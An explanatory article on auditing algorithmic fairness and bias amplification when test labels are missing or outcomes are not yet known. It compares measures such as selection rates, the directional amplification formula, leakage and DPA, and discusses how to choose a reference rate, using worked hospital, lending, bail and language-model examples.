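# Measuring Fairness and Bias Amplification Without Test Labels or Before the Outcome Is Known

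## What a fairness measurement needs, and five ways the label can be missing

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how statistical models treat different groups of people and when a difference in treatment is unfair. Lenders use such models to predict who will repay, courts to predict who will reoffend, and hospitals to look for disease in scans. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures, and most compare the model's outputs with the correct answers to see whether the model makes more mistakes for one group than another.

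That comparison needs correct answers, and often nobody has them. A hospital may hold thousands of scans that no doctor has read. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. When a model fills a gap in a sentence, there is no correct answer to check against. An auditor can still measure something in each case, but what they can measure depends on why the answers are missing.

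### The parts of a measurement

A hospital might use a model to look for a lung disease in chest scans. The model gives each patient, or case, a score meant to estimate the probability that the patient has the disease. The hospital picks a threshold, and the model flags every patient whose score is above it. The prediction is whether the model flags the patient. The label is the recorded correct answer, which here is whether the patient has the disease. A case with a prediction but no label is an unlabelled case. The group is the characteristic by which the auditor wants to compare patients, such as sex or race.

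The threshold reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that a threshold of one half is best if a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad, and that the threshold should be higher if false alarms are worse.

Suppose the hospital scans 100 patients in each of two groups. The model gives each patient a score of either 20% or 60%, and the threshold is 50%. The counts are invented.

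| Group | Score | Flagged | Patients | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | yes | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| A | 20% | no | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 60% | yes | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 20% | no | 75 | 15 | 60 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags, which is 50% in group A and 25% in group B. Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups, and this model is far from it. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome is true, which is 40% in A and 30% in B.

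The true positive rate is the share of people the model flags among those for whom the outcome is true. In A, the model flags 30 of the 40 sick patients, or 75%. In B, it flags 15 of 30, or 50%, so it is twice as likely to miss a sick patient in B as in A. The false positive rate is the share the model flags among people for whom the outcome is not true. It flags 20 of 60 healthy patients in A (33%) and 10 of 70 in B (14%).

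Scores are calibrated within groups if, in each group, the share of patients with a given score who have the disease matches that score. Of the patients with a score of 60%, 30 of 50 in A and 15 of 25 in B have the disease, which is 60% in both groups. Of those with a score of 20%, 10 of 50 in A and 15 of 75 in B have it, which is 20% in both. The scores are therefore perfectly calibrated in both groups, even though the error rates differ a good deal. Calibration and equal error rates generally conflict when base rates differ, as they do here. Calibration also describes all the patients who share a score, so it does not give any one patient's probability of being ill.

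Now cover the last two columns of the table, as if no doctor had looked at the scans. The selection rates survive and nothing else does. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, write the measures in a form that makes the reason plain. Let *s* be a group's selection rate, *b* its base rate, and *j* the share of the group that is both flagged and ill. Then

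true positive rate = *j* / *b*

false positive rate = (*s* − *j*) / (1 − *b*)

For group A, *s* is 0.5, *b* is 0.4 and *j* is 0.3. Only *s* can be measured without labels. An auditor who gets *b* from another source, such as national health statistics, still can't calculate the true positive rate. If 40 patients in A are ill and the model flags 50, the flagged patients could include all 40 or none of them, so the true positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The auditor needs information about individual cases to find out how many of the ill patients were flagged.

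Comparing only selection rates is sometimes reasonable. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that some decisions, such as release from jail, are good for the person whatever the outcome would have been, and that the recorded outcome may be too poor a measurement to use. But equal selection rates can hide very unequal treatment. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires at the same rate from two groups, choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The company satisfies demographic parity, but it hires more unqualified people from the second group, who then perform worse and leave their group with a bad track record.

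Bias amplification compares a model's outputs with a reference, usually its training data, and measures how much stronger the link between group and outcome is in the outputs. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for models that describe images. In the training set, the cook was a man in 33% of the cooking images. Among the new images that the trained model described as cooking, it described the cook as a man in only 16%. This comparison required no labels for the new images, only the assumption that they resembled the training images. Other amplification formulas need some labels.

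All of these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. A missing group label is a different problem from a missing outcome and has its own methods, and everything below assumes group membership is known.

### Five reasons why a label is missing

Sometimes the label is missing because no single answer is correct. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, give the example "The [blank] went on a walk", where many words fit, so hiring annotators would not help. An auditor can still count what the model writes, such as how often it puts "he" rather than "she" next to a given occupation, but the true positive rate is undefined. Measuring amplification also requires a reference rate, and Wang and Russakovsky conclude that whoever does the measuring has to set it subjectively.

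An unread medical scan is a much easier case. The patient either has the disease or does not, and a radiologist could find out, but this takes time and money. Gao and Gronsbell report that labelling one medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes, whereas crowd workers can label two everyday photographs a second. At 2 to 15 minutes each, 10,000 scans would take about 330 to 2,500 hours. Labelling a discharge summary can take ten minutes, and often several clinicians have to agree on the label. The natural remedy is to have doctors read a random sample and estimate the rest. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, and Gao and Gronsbell both combine a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones to make such estimates more precise. The sample has to be random because if doctors read only the scans that looked suspicious, the labelled patients would no longer represent the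 others.

No expert can look up whether a defendant released today will commit a crime next year, because the outcome does not exist yet. Wang and Russakovsky contrast this with image recognition, where two images with identical pixels have the same correct label. Two defendants with identical files can have different outcomes, and their risk can change with circumstances. Some of these labels become available later. Until then, an auditor has to use data on earlier defendants and assume that the present ones are like them.

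When a lender refuses a loan, waiting will not reveal whether the applicant would have repaid it. The lender sees repayment only from the people it lent to, and the same problem arises wherever a decision determines who has an outcome at all. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation selective labels. The auditor wants to know a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened to a person under a decision that nobody made. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered the problem while consulting for a microlending company. Repayment records showed who was right when the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but no such records existed when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved.

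Suppose a lender approves 60 of the 100 applicants in a group, and 48 of the 60 repay. We don't know how many of the 40 refused applicants would have repaid, but we can still calculate the range of possible rates. If none would have, the base rate of repayment is 48%; if all would have, it is 88%. The true positive rate, here the share of good payers who got a loan, is therefore between 48 out of 88 (55%) and 48 out of 48 (100%). When two groups have ranges this wide, the ranges can easily overlap, leaving it unclear which group the lender treated worse.

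Dropping the refused applicants and calculating with the rest doesn't work for this measure. Everyone left in the data got a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group and the gap is always zero, however unfair the lender was. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this, and also proves that for two other measures a zero gap among accepted people doesn't guarantee a zero gap in the whole population. The paper allows for two readings of the missing label. A refused applicant may have a hidden ability to repay, or repayment of a loan that was never made may be undefined. On the second reading, even the range of 55% to 100% describes only an imagined world in which the refused applicants got loans.

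The hidden share can be large. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studied 2,676 patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,650 of them (61.7%), nobody can ever know whether they would have recovered, because life support was withdrawn. The paper distinguishes these labels from ones that somebody could still collect. A panel of 38 experts gave their opinions of these patients, but unlike a radiologist reading a scan, they were judging an outcome that nobody can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns against treating these opinions as ground truth, because experts may disagree when the outcome is really uncertain, not because one of them has made an error.

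The last situation is easy to overlook because the data contain a label, but it is a proxy label, a recorded outcome used in place of the one that matters. Courts, for example, want to know who will offend, but their records show who was arrested. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists other proxies, such as the cost of care for medical need and a supervisor's review for job performance. A proxy distorts a fairness measurement most when its errors differ by group. Mitchell and colleagues note that if police are more likely to arrest members of one group after the same offence, that group will look more criminal in the data. Gao and Gronsbell describe a well-known case in health care, where a commercial system that guided treatment decisions for millions of American patients predicted cost rather than medical need. Black patients incurred lower costs than white patients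 with a comparable burden of illness, so the system picked too few of them for extra care.

Here every formula still returns a number, and no check within the dataset will expose the fault. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", since a gap between groups could come from biased records or from a real difference. The first check is therefore to find out who produced the labels and how. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks dataset makers to document this and to point out any proxies.

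### What can be computed in each situation

In the table below, "computed" means the auditor can calculate the measure from the data on file. "Estimated" means some labelled cases stand in for the unlabelled ones, and the error depends on how well the labelled cases represent the unlabelled ones. "Bounded" means the data limit the measure to a range but don't determine a single value. "Not defined" means the measure has no true value.

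| Why the label is missing | Selection rate | Base rate, true and false positive rates | Calibration within groups | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single answer is correct (a blank in a sentence) | computed | not defined | not defined | computed, once someone chooses a reference rate |
| Nobody has recorded the answer (unread scans) | computed | estimated from a labelled sample | estimated from a labelled sample | computed or estimated, depending on the formula |
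| The event is still to come (reoffending) | computed | estimated from earlier cases | estimated from earlier cases | computed against past records |
| The decision hides the outcome (a refused loan) | computed | bounded; estimated under extra assumptions | computed for approved applicants, bounded for all | computed against approved applicants, bounded against all |
| The record stands in for something else (arrest) | computed | computed for arrest, at best bounded for offending | computed for arrest, at best bounded for offending | computed against arrests, at best bounded against offending |

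The "extra assumptions" in the row on refused loans affect how precise an auditor's answer can be. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes two options. An auditor can assume that labels are missing at random, meaning that the decision was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics, and get a single estimate, or do without that assumption and get a range. The assumption is often doubtful because judges and borrowers act on information that no dataset contains, as Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy stress in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), and ignoring that information makes an evaluation misleading. For arrest and offending, even a useful range requires a limit, set from outside the data, on how wrong the records can be.

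Bias amplification can be measured in some form in every row, which makes it attractive but also easy to misuse. A model that reproduces its reference exactly has zero amplification, even if the reference is unjust. Wang and Russakovsky themselves advise against using it off the shelf as a fairness measure when the truth is unknown or isn't what the model should match.

Real cases often belong in several rows at once, and bail belongs in three. First, the crime or missed court date that a risk tool predicts has not happened yet. Second, it will never be observed for people who stay in jail until trial, which can depend on money as well as on the judge. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a judge may set an amount that the defendant then cannot pay, so two people with the same bail decision can have different chances of leaving a record. Third,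 for people who are released, the record shows arrests rather than crimes. Mitchell and colleagues add that judges may never have released some kinds of defendant, which leaves no comparable people to learn from. One workaround is to assume that all such defendants would have offended, but they consider this unlikely to be true.

An auditor of a bail tool can therefore immediately compute how often it flags each group, without any labels. Once arrest outcomes are known, the auditor can also compute the true positive rate for arrest among released defendants. But most people who ask whether the tool is fair are thinking of the true positive rate for offending among all defendants. To estimate that rate, the auditor has to account for defendants who are still in jail and offences that led to no arrest, both of which widen the range of possible values.

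## Computing bias amplification, and which labels each formula needs

An auditor can often compute bias amplification without new labels, but the term refers to several formulas. These require different information about the new cases, and they can give different answers about whether a model amplifies bias.

### The original formula

Zhao and colleagues studied two collections of labelled photographs. imSitu shows people doing things such as cooking, and COCO shows everyday scenes with objects such as ovens and keyboards. Researchers call the activity or object the task. For each task and gender, the formula starts from a bias score:

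bias score = images with both the task and the gender / images with the task and a person of either gender

The training score comes from the training labels, and the predicted score comes from the model's outputs on new images. In the cooking example, the score for women rose from 0.67 to 0.84, a change of 0.17. The overall measure averages these changes:

amplification = sum of (predicted score − training score) / number of tasks

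The sum includes only pairs of task and gender with a training score above one half, or above 1/*n* if there are *n* groups.

The formula needs no labels for the new images because it uses only the existing training labels and predictions, including the predicted gender of each person. It does need enough new images to estimate the shares. On test images, the average rise was 0.042 for imSitu and 0.040 for COCO, or about 4 percentage points.

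### Three faults

Wang and Russakovsky showed that this formula can miss amplification and can even get its sign wrong. One fault is that it ignores any group below the cut-off. Suppose 40 of 50 people in group 1 are positive, 10 of 50 in group 2, and 20 of 30 in group 3. Only group 1 is above the cut-off of one third, with 40 of the 70 positives. A model gets group 1 exactly right, but predicts "negative" for everyone in group 2 and "positive" for everyone in group 3. This makes the differences between the groups much larger, but the formula gives zero because group 1 still has 40 of the 70 predicted positives.

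Another fault is that the formula confuses a large group with a favoured one. Take this example with two groups:

| Group | Truly negative | Truly positive | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 0 of 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 of 30 |

People in group 2 are twice as likely to be positive, and the model exaggerates this difference by predicting positive for everyone in group 2 and no one in group 1. But group 1 is three times as large and supplies 30 of the 50 true positives, or 60%, so the formula treats "positive" as typical of group 1. Group 1's share of the 30 predicted positives is 0, so the result is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias.

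This happens in real data too. Men appear in 56% of COCO's oven images, so the formula counts ovens as male. But men appear in about 71% of the images overall, so they are underrepresented in the oven images. The model strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the formula gave −0.10.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. Among images labelled as containing a keyboard, the share of men rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. The model may have wrongly predicted keyboards in images of men, or wrongly predicted men in images of keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky checked against the true labels and found that the model predicted too few keyboards in images of men. But in images that did contain a keyboard, it labelled 78% of the people as men, when the true figure was 70%. The gender predictor was therefore the part to fix, and finding that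 out required the true labels.

### The directional formula

Their replacement has two versions. Group-to-task amplification measures how a person's group affects the predicted task, and task-to-group amplification measures how the task affects the predicted group. For each pair of group and task, the differences are

group-to-task: P(task predicted | in the group) − P(task true | in the group)

task-to-group: P(group predicted | task true) − P(in the group | task true)

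where P(*x* | *y*) means the share of cases with *x* among the cases with *y*. If the group and the task occur together more often than chance would produce, meaning that P(both) is greater than P(group) × P(task), the difference keeps its sign. Otherwise it changes sign. Amplification is the average over all pairs.

The table shows what an auditor has to know about each new case to compute each part.

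| Part of the formula | Needed for each new case |
|---|---|
| P(task predicted, given the group) | the prediction and the person's group |
| P(task true, given the group) | nothing if it comes from training data; otherwise the group and the task label |
| P(group predicted, given a true task) | the predicted group and the task label |
| P(in the group, given a true task) | nothing if it comes from training data; otherwise the group and the task label |
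| Direction (the sign) | nothing; it comes from training data |

Group-to-task amplification needs only group labels if the reference rate comes from the training data. Task-to-group amplification needs task labels regardless of where the reference rate comes from, because someone has to identify the new cases where the task is true. A hospital with unread scans can therefore compute only group-to-task amplification. Not having task-to-group amplification matters little in most applications, because few systems have a good reason to predict someone's gender or race.

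Published results don't always use the version that needs fewer labels. Wang and Russakovsky take only the direction from training data and measure everything else on a labelled test set. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, also measure the reference rate on the test set. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, take it from the training set. An auditor without test labels also has to use the training set, and then has to consider whether the new cases resemble the training cases.

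In the example with two groups, the reference rates are 1/3 and 2/3, and the predicted rates are 0 and 1. Group 1's difference is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, which changes sign to +1/3 because positive outcomes are less common than average in that group. Group 2's difference is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The average is +0.33, whereas the old formula gave −0.6.

### Half the change in the gap

With two groups and one yes/no task, the group-to-task formula becomes very simple. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the reference rates, with *r*₁ the higher, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the selection rates. The overall reference rate lies between *r*₁ and *r*₂, so group 1 has the task more often than chance and group 2 less often. The formula therefore keeps the sign for group 1 and changes it for group 2:

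amplification = ½ [(*s*₁ − *r*₁) − (*s*₂ − *r*₂)]

= ½ [(*s*₁ − *s*₂) − (*r*₁ − *r*₂)]

In this formula, bias amplification is half the difference between the predicted gap and the reference gap. The hospital model flagged 50% of patients in group A and 25% in group B. If 40% of A and 30% of B had the disease in the training scans, the predicted gap is 25 percentage points and the reference gap is 10, so amplification is 7.5 points.

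If several models share one reference, ranking them by amplification is the same as ranking them by *s*₁ − *s*₂, the gap that demographic parity requires to be zero. The reference only shifts every model's score by the same amount, so a model that flagged both groups equally often would score −5 points here.

A negative score can also be misleading. Suppose the model flagged 10% of A and 60% of B. The gap would be five times as large as in the training data and in the opposite direction, but the formula would give −30 points, as if the model had greatly reduced the bias. Reporting both gaps next to the score is safer.

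Some papers don't halve the difference. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies automated scoring of English language learners, subtracts the data gap from the predicted gap, so the hospital's 7.5 points would become 15. It also splits the result into types of error, which is possible when labels exist for the same cases. In any group, the selection rate minus the base rate equals the share of cases that are false positives minus the share that are false negatives. Out of 100 patients in each group, the hospital model wrongly flagged 20 and missed 10 in A, and wrongly flagged 10 and missed 15 in B. The selection rate is therefore 10 points above the base rate in A and 5 points below it in B, which again gives a difference of 15. But a group with 20 false positives and 20 false negatives would contribute nothing, so a model can score zero and still make many mistakes.

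The formula fails when the reference rates are equal, because then neither group has the task more often than chance and there is no existing bias to set the direction. In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) built such a case from COMPAS, a dataset about people who had been arrested, by sampling 874 people for each combination of race (Black or white) and rearrest (yes or no). The directional formula gave zero, even though a model trained on these data predicted rearrest for 603 of the 1,748 white people (34%) and 800 of the 1,748 Black people (46%).

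To get a meaningful number, someone has to choose the direction by hand. Wang and Russakovsky did so in a sentence-completion experiment, where they moved equal reference rates apart by a ten-millionth, towards the gender that another dataset associated with each occupation. If we do the same for COMPAS, our choice affects only the sign of the result. Amplification is about 5.6 points if we make Black people the group with the higher reference rate, and about −5.6 if we choose white people.

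### Thresholds and repeated training

For a given formula, measured amplification still depends on the model's threshold. The COCO model in the original study labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true share was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the gender predictor's threshold so that the shares matched, which reduced amplification under the original formula from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction, which pushes the predicted gender ratios towards the training ratios, reduced it only to 0.021.

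Most of the average amplification therefore seems to have come from a general tendency to predict "man". An average near zero doesn't rule out amplification for particular objects, since rises and falls cancel out. An auditor can make the same adjustment without test labels. If 71% of people in the training data are men, the auditor can set the threshold so that the 71% of people with the highest scores count as men. But if the system in use has a badly chosen threshold, that threshold affects its users, so the auditor should also report the unadjusted number.

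Retraining the same model can also change the result, because training involves random choices and two runs can produce equally accurate models that treat groups differently. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of image model five times each to predict whether a face was young or had a big nose. The types ranked consistently by average precision, a measure of accuracy, but their 95% confidence intervals for amplification overlapped, so the experiment couldn't show which type was fairest. The researchers also reviewed 48 fairness papers from major conferences and found that 25 reported fairness results without error bars.

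The interval an auditor needs depends on the claim. Showing that a training method reduces amplification requires training several models. For a single finished model, the uncertainty that matters comes from the limited number of test cases. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) calculates this second kind of interval for image generators, using the Clopper–Pearson method for proportions. The hospital's result came from only 100 patients per group. If we treat the reference as exact, the 95% interval around 7.5 points runs from about 1 to 14, so the true amplification could be small.

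To find out what makes amplification larger or smaller, Hall and colleagues inverted some of the images in standard datasets, treated inverted and normal images as two groups, and controlled how strongly group was linked to the correct class. They trained 20 to 50 models for most settings. Amplification was highest early in training, fell as the models became more accurate, and rose slightly near the end. It was greater for models with very low or very high capacity than for those in between. It was smaller with very small or very large training sets.

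They attribute this to models first learning whatever is easiest to recognise. Inversion is easy to recognise, so the models relied on it before they learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers made inversion the class and the object the group, the models weakened the bias early in training instead. The groups were artificial and the tasks were simple yes/no ones, so the pattern may not hold for gender or race. Still, it gives an auditor good reason to repeat the measurement whenever a developer retrains a model or changes its size.

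### Guessing the group from the outputs

A model can learn a gendered association from an unlabelled feature even when the dataset is balanced for every labelled task. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of cooking images that also show children. If children appear with women more often across the dataset, a model that associates children with cooking will predict cooking too often for women.

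To detect such associations, they train a second model to guess a person's gender from the tasks in the image. Leakage is the accuracy of these guesses. If gender is easier to guess from the first model's outputs than from the true labels, the model has strengthened the link. However, a model that makes random mistakes would blur the link, so the true labels aren't a fair comparison. The researchers therefore flip true labels at random until the labels are as inaccurate as the model:

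leakage amplification = accuracy of guesses from the model's outputs − accuracy of guesses from equally inaccurate labels

On COCO, the guesses were right 67.7% of the time with the true labels, 60.4% after the random flips, and 73.2% with the model's outputs, so leakage amplification was about 12.9 points. Balancing the training data did not reduce it. Among models that did not have to predict gender, amplification was 9.9 points with the original data and 10.4 with nearly balanced data. The correction that had roughly halved the original measure on COCO did not reduce leakage amplification either, leaving it at 13.2 points.

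This measure requires each new case's group and enough task labels to estimate the model's accuracy. Those labels could come from earlier cases if the new ones are similar. It has no direction and gives one number for all tasks together. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) still uses it, averaging over five runs because of randomness in the measurement.

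The results also depend on how good the guesses are. A better guesser might find patterns that the first one missed, so each leakage figure is a lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. For the 2018 results, Wang and colleagues guessed gender from the model's raw scores but from yes/no labels in the dataset. Raw scores contain more information, which could account for some of the amplification. Tokas and colleagues found leakage amplification below 0.003 in a balanced subset of COCO, although they used different models and fewer objects. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) describes work in which a similar measure for image captions changes with the software that converts sentences into numbers.

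DPA, short for directional predictability amplification, is an attempt to combine leakage with direction. In the group-to-task version, one guesser predicts the true task from a person's group, and another predicts the model's output from the group. Let *d* be the score of the guesses about the data, after random flips to match the model's accuracy, and *m* the score of the guesses about the model. Then

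DPA = (*m* − *d*) / (*m* + *d*)

The result lies between −1 and 1. The same absolute rise gives a larger result when the starting point is low. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 gives 0.20, whereas going from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.03. Group-to-task DPA needs group labels for the new cases and some task labels to estimate accuracy. The task-to-group version needs task labels throughout.

Tokas and colleagues ranked nine image models by how strongly the concept of gender influenced their predictions, and compared this ranking with DPA's. With balanced training data, DPA produced the same ranking, while the directional formula gave zero for every model. With unbalanced data, DPA swapped two neighbouring models. They also added a hidden clue to a balanced dataset by changing a single pixel in some images. As the clue became more strongly linked to gender, DPA rose from 0.08 to 0.14, while the directional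 formula stayed at zero.

These are good results for detecting hidden associations, but DPA defines "unbiased" differently. Tokas and colleagues give the example of an employer who hires 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women. The hiring rate is 25% for both, so the directional formula finds no bias in the data. DPA does, because guessing "rejected" for everyone is right 75% of the time. If a model hired 10% of each group, that guess would be right 90% of the time, and DPA (with accuracy as the score) would report amplification even though the model treated men and women equally. The researchers themselves recommend the directional formula for hiring.

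The two formulas can also disagree because DPA adjusts for accuracy. On COMPAS data with unequal group sizes, the task-to-group score for one model was −0.078 with the directional formula and +0.063 with DPA. The model identified race correctly only about 69% of the time. Its predictions showed a weaker link between race and rearrest than the data did, but a stronger one than random mistakes at the same rate would have left. The directional formula is the better choice for measuring how the outputs differ from the data, and DPA is better for checking whether the model's errors follow a pattern. DPA can't be used to identify which tasks are responsible, because it gives only a total over all groups and tasks.

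### Combinations of attributes

Bias can also arise from combinations of labelled attributes, even when each attribute looks harmless alone. In imSitu, images of unloading show more men than women, and so do indoor images. But images of people unloading things indoors show more women, often with laundry or dishes. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang extended both earlier formulas to all combinations of attributes that occur in the data. In one test, they added white pixels to the corners of images of handwritten digits, so that each corner was equally common in two groups but certain combinations were not. Images with one pair of white corners belonged to the first group 80% of the time in training and 92% in the predictions, but the formulas for single attributes gave an amplification of zero.

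They also average the absolute size of each change, so that rises and falls can't cancel. For single attributes in a balanced version of imSitu, task-to-group amplification was 0.007 with signs and 0.119 without them. However, the unsigned measure doesn't show whether a model strengthened or weakened a stereotype, as Tokas and colleagues demonstrate by simplifying the formula. Random noise also pushes the average up, because every chance difference counts as positive. If a combination appears in only four images, one error can change its rate by 25 points. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) warns that such rare combinations can have too much influence on the total. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang suggest reporting the results with and without signs, which seems sensible.

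The label requirements are the same as for single attributes. The undirected version needs only predictions, the version that measures the effect of group on attributes needs group labels, and the version that measures the effect of attributes on group needs attribute labels. No version can detect bias from unlabelled things, such as the children in the cooking images.

### When new cases differ from the training data

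A reference rate from training data is only useful if the base rates in each group have stayed the same. Suppose they have changed at the hospital, and 50% of the new patients in group A and 25% in group B have the disease. A perfect model would flag those shares, but with the old reference rates of 40% and 30%, the formula would still report 7.5 points of amplification. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* likewise points out that, for combinations of attributes, the measure mixes changes in the data with bias from the model.

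The auditor can't separate the two using the new predictions alone, but can, for example, run the formula on labelled scans from the training period that the model did not train on. If amplification is near zero there and 7.5 points on the new scans, something about the cases has changed, because the model is the same. The patients may be different, or the model may perform worse on images from a new scanner. Comparing ages, symptoms and equipment between the two periods can help find the cause, though base rates can change even when all of these look the same.

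Having doctors read a random sample of the new scans from each group is more reliable. Estimating a base rate of around 35% to within 5 percentage points takes about 350 scans per group, or roughly 12 to 88 hours of reading at 2 to 15 minutes per scan.

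## Choosing the reference when no answer is correct

Unlike a set of unread scans, a fill-in-the-blank sentence has no true rate to find. So before an auditor can judge whether a language model exaggerates the link between gender and occupation, the auditor has to decide how strong that link should be.

Amplification works best as a fairness measure when the model should match a known truth. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of detecting automated accounts on social media. An account is either automated or it isn't, so a detector that flags one region's accounts too often has made mistakes. When there is no correct answer, differing from the reference is a fault only if there was a good reason to match it.

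### One set of outputs, four references

In 2021, Wang and Russakovsky used FitBERT, a program that fills in blanks using Google's language model BERT, to demonstrate the problem. They combined "is" or "was" with ten common adjectives to build 20 sentence patterns, such as "He was a good cook". They took the occupations from WinoBias, a dataset that marks 40 occupations as typical of men or of women. They dropped four from each group because they couldn't match them to labour statistics. For example, "attendant" could mean a flight attendant or a parking attendant.

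To measure task-to-group amplification, they gave the model the occupation and recorded the probability of each pronoun. To measure group-to-task amplification, they gave it the pronoun and recorded the probability of each occupation. They used probabilities instead of the model's top choice because no answer was correct.

They then compared the same outputs with four references. Two of them were equal shares, first for "he" and "she" and then for "he", "she" and "they". Equal shares have no direction, so the researchers took it from WinoBias. Another reference came from counting how often each occupation appeared with gendered words in English Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text. The last was US labour statistics for 2016. The results Wang and Russakovsky report are as follows, in percentage points:

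| Reference | Task-to-group | Group-to-task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, two pronouns | 13.7 ± 2.3 | 0.84 ± 0.54 |
| Equal shares, three pronouns | 9.1 ± 1.5 | 0.56 ± 0.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.7 ± 3.1 | −0.02 ± 0.43 |
| US labour statistics | −12.5 ± 0.3 | −0.89 ± 0.54 |

FitBERT substantially strengthens or weakens the link between gender and occupation, depending on the reference. The two columns aren't comparable with each other. In the group-to-task column, the probability is spread over 32 occupations, so the differences are bound to be small.

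With equal shares as the reference and two pronouns, the 13.7 points in the task-to-group column imply that FitBERT gave the stereotypical pronoun an average probability of about 64%. If each occupation leans towards the same gender under every reference, the stereotypical share is about 60% in Wikipedia and 76% in the labour statistics. FitBERT's 64% is therefore well above equal shares, slightly above the Wikipedia share and well below the labour-market share.

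The scores for three pronouns are almost exactly two-thirds of those for two, as we would expect if "they" added almost nothing to the total but the formula divided it by three instead of two. So the lower scores probably don't mean there was less bias.

The Wikipedia figures are rough. "She went to see the doctor" counts as a link between women and doctors, although the sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender. Wang and Russakovsky included these figures only to show the effect of changing the reference.

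### How opposite biases cancel out

Wang and Russakovsky say that FitBERT shows no amplification relative to the labour statistics, but they warn against concluding that it is fair. The model favoured "he" overall, which strengthened the existing link between gender and occupation where most workers are men and weakened it where most are women. These two effects cancel out in the formula.

Suppose 80% of engineers and 20% of nurses are men, and a model writes "he" for 95% of engineers and 35% of nurses. Amplification of each occupation's majority gender is +15 points for engineers and −15 for nurses, so the average is zero. But the model writes "he" 15 points too often in both occupations, and only one engineer in 20 in its output is a woman. An auditor should therefore report each occupation separately, along with the average change in the share of "he".

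More recent language models often over-represent women instead. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) analysed stories by ten models about people in 106 occupations. The median share of men was 47% in US labour statistics and 57% in people's ratings of gender stereotypes, but below 20% for every model. The measured bias has the same sign with either reference, because the models wrote about too few men by both standards.

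An average can still hide differences between occupations. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), four models generated fictional workers in 41 occupations. Women were modestly overrepresented on average, but men were overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

### Four candidate references

Suppose a model writes stories about software developers, and 25% of the developers are women. The table compares this share with four possible references, using invented figures.

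| Reference | What the auditor learns | Women in the reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | what the model added to its source text | 30% | −5 points |
| Present society | whether the stories reflect today's workforce | 20% | +5 points |
| Equal shares | whether one gender is the default | 50% | −25 points |
| Society corrected for past injustice | whether the stories continue an old exclusion | 40% | −15 points |

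Training data are the natural reference for a developer who wants to know whether the model itself has added bias. Wang and Russakovsky also argue that errors can do more harm when they follow an existing pattern. Wrongly describing women as cooking, for example, has a worse connotation than making the same mistake about men. But a developer whose model shows zero amplification is still responsible for choosing sexist training text. Using this reference also requires access to the training data and a way to find the passages that correspond to the prompts.

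Present society is a better reference when readers will take the output as a description of the world, as in an article about the labour market. Statistics are often public, so outsiders can check the result. However, these statistics reflect past and present discrimination as well as people's own choices, and they describe one country at one time.

Reference figures also depend on how statisticians group jobs. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares image generators with US labour statistics for 20 occupations. For "cleaner", 8–20% of the generated people were women, against a reference of 46%. That 46% is a weighted average of the figures for janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) and maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). Women are underrepresented either way, by 9 to 21 percentage points if "cleaner" means the first job and by 69 to 81 points if it means the second.

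The argument for equal shares is that a model shouldn't assume a gender when the prompt doesn't indicate one. Readers, especially children, may otherwise learn that certain jobs belong to men or to women. This reference needs no outside data, but the auditor has to choose which groups to include. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that none of 22 language models used neopronouns, which are newer alternatives to "he" and "she", unless the prompt contained them. If neopronouns count as a group, every model falls short of equal shares, but few people would want neopronouns to appear as often as "she". Ethnic groups raise the same difficulty, because some are much larger than others.

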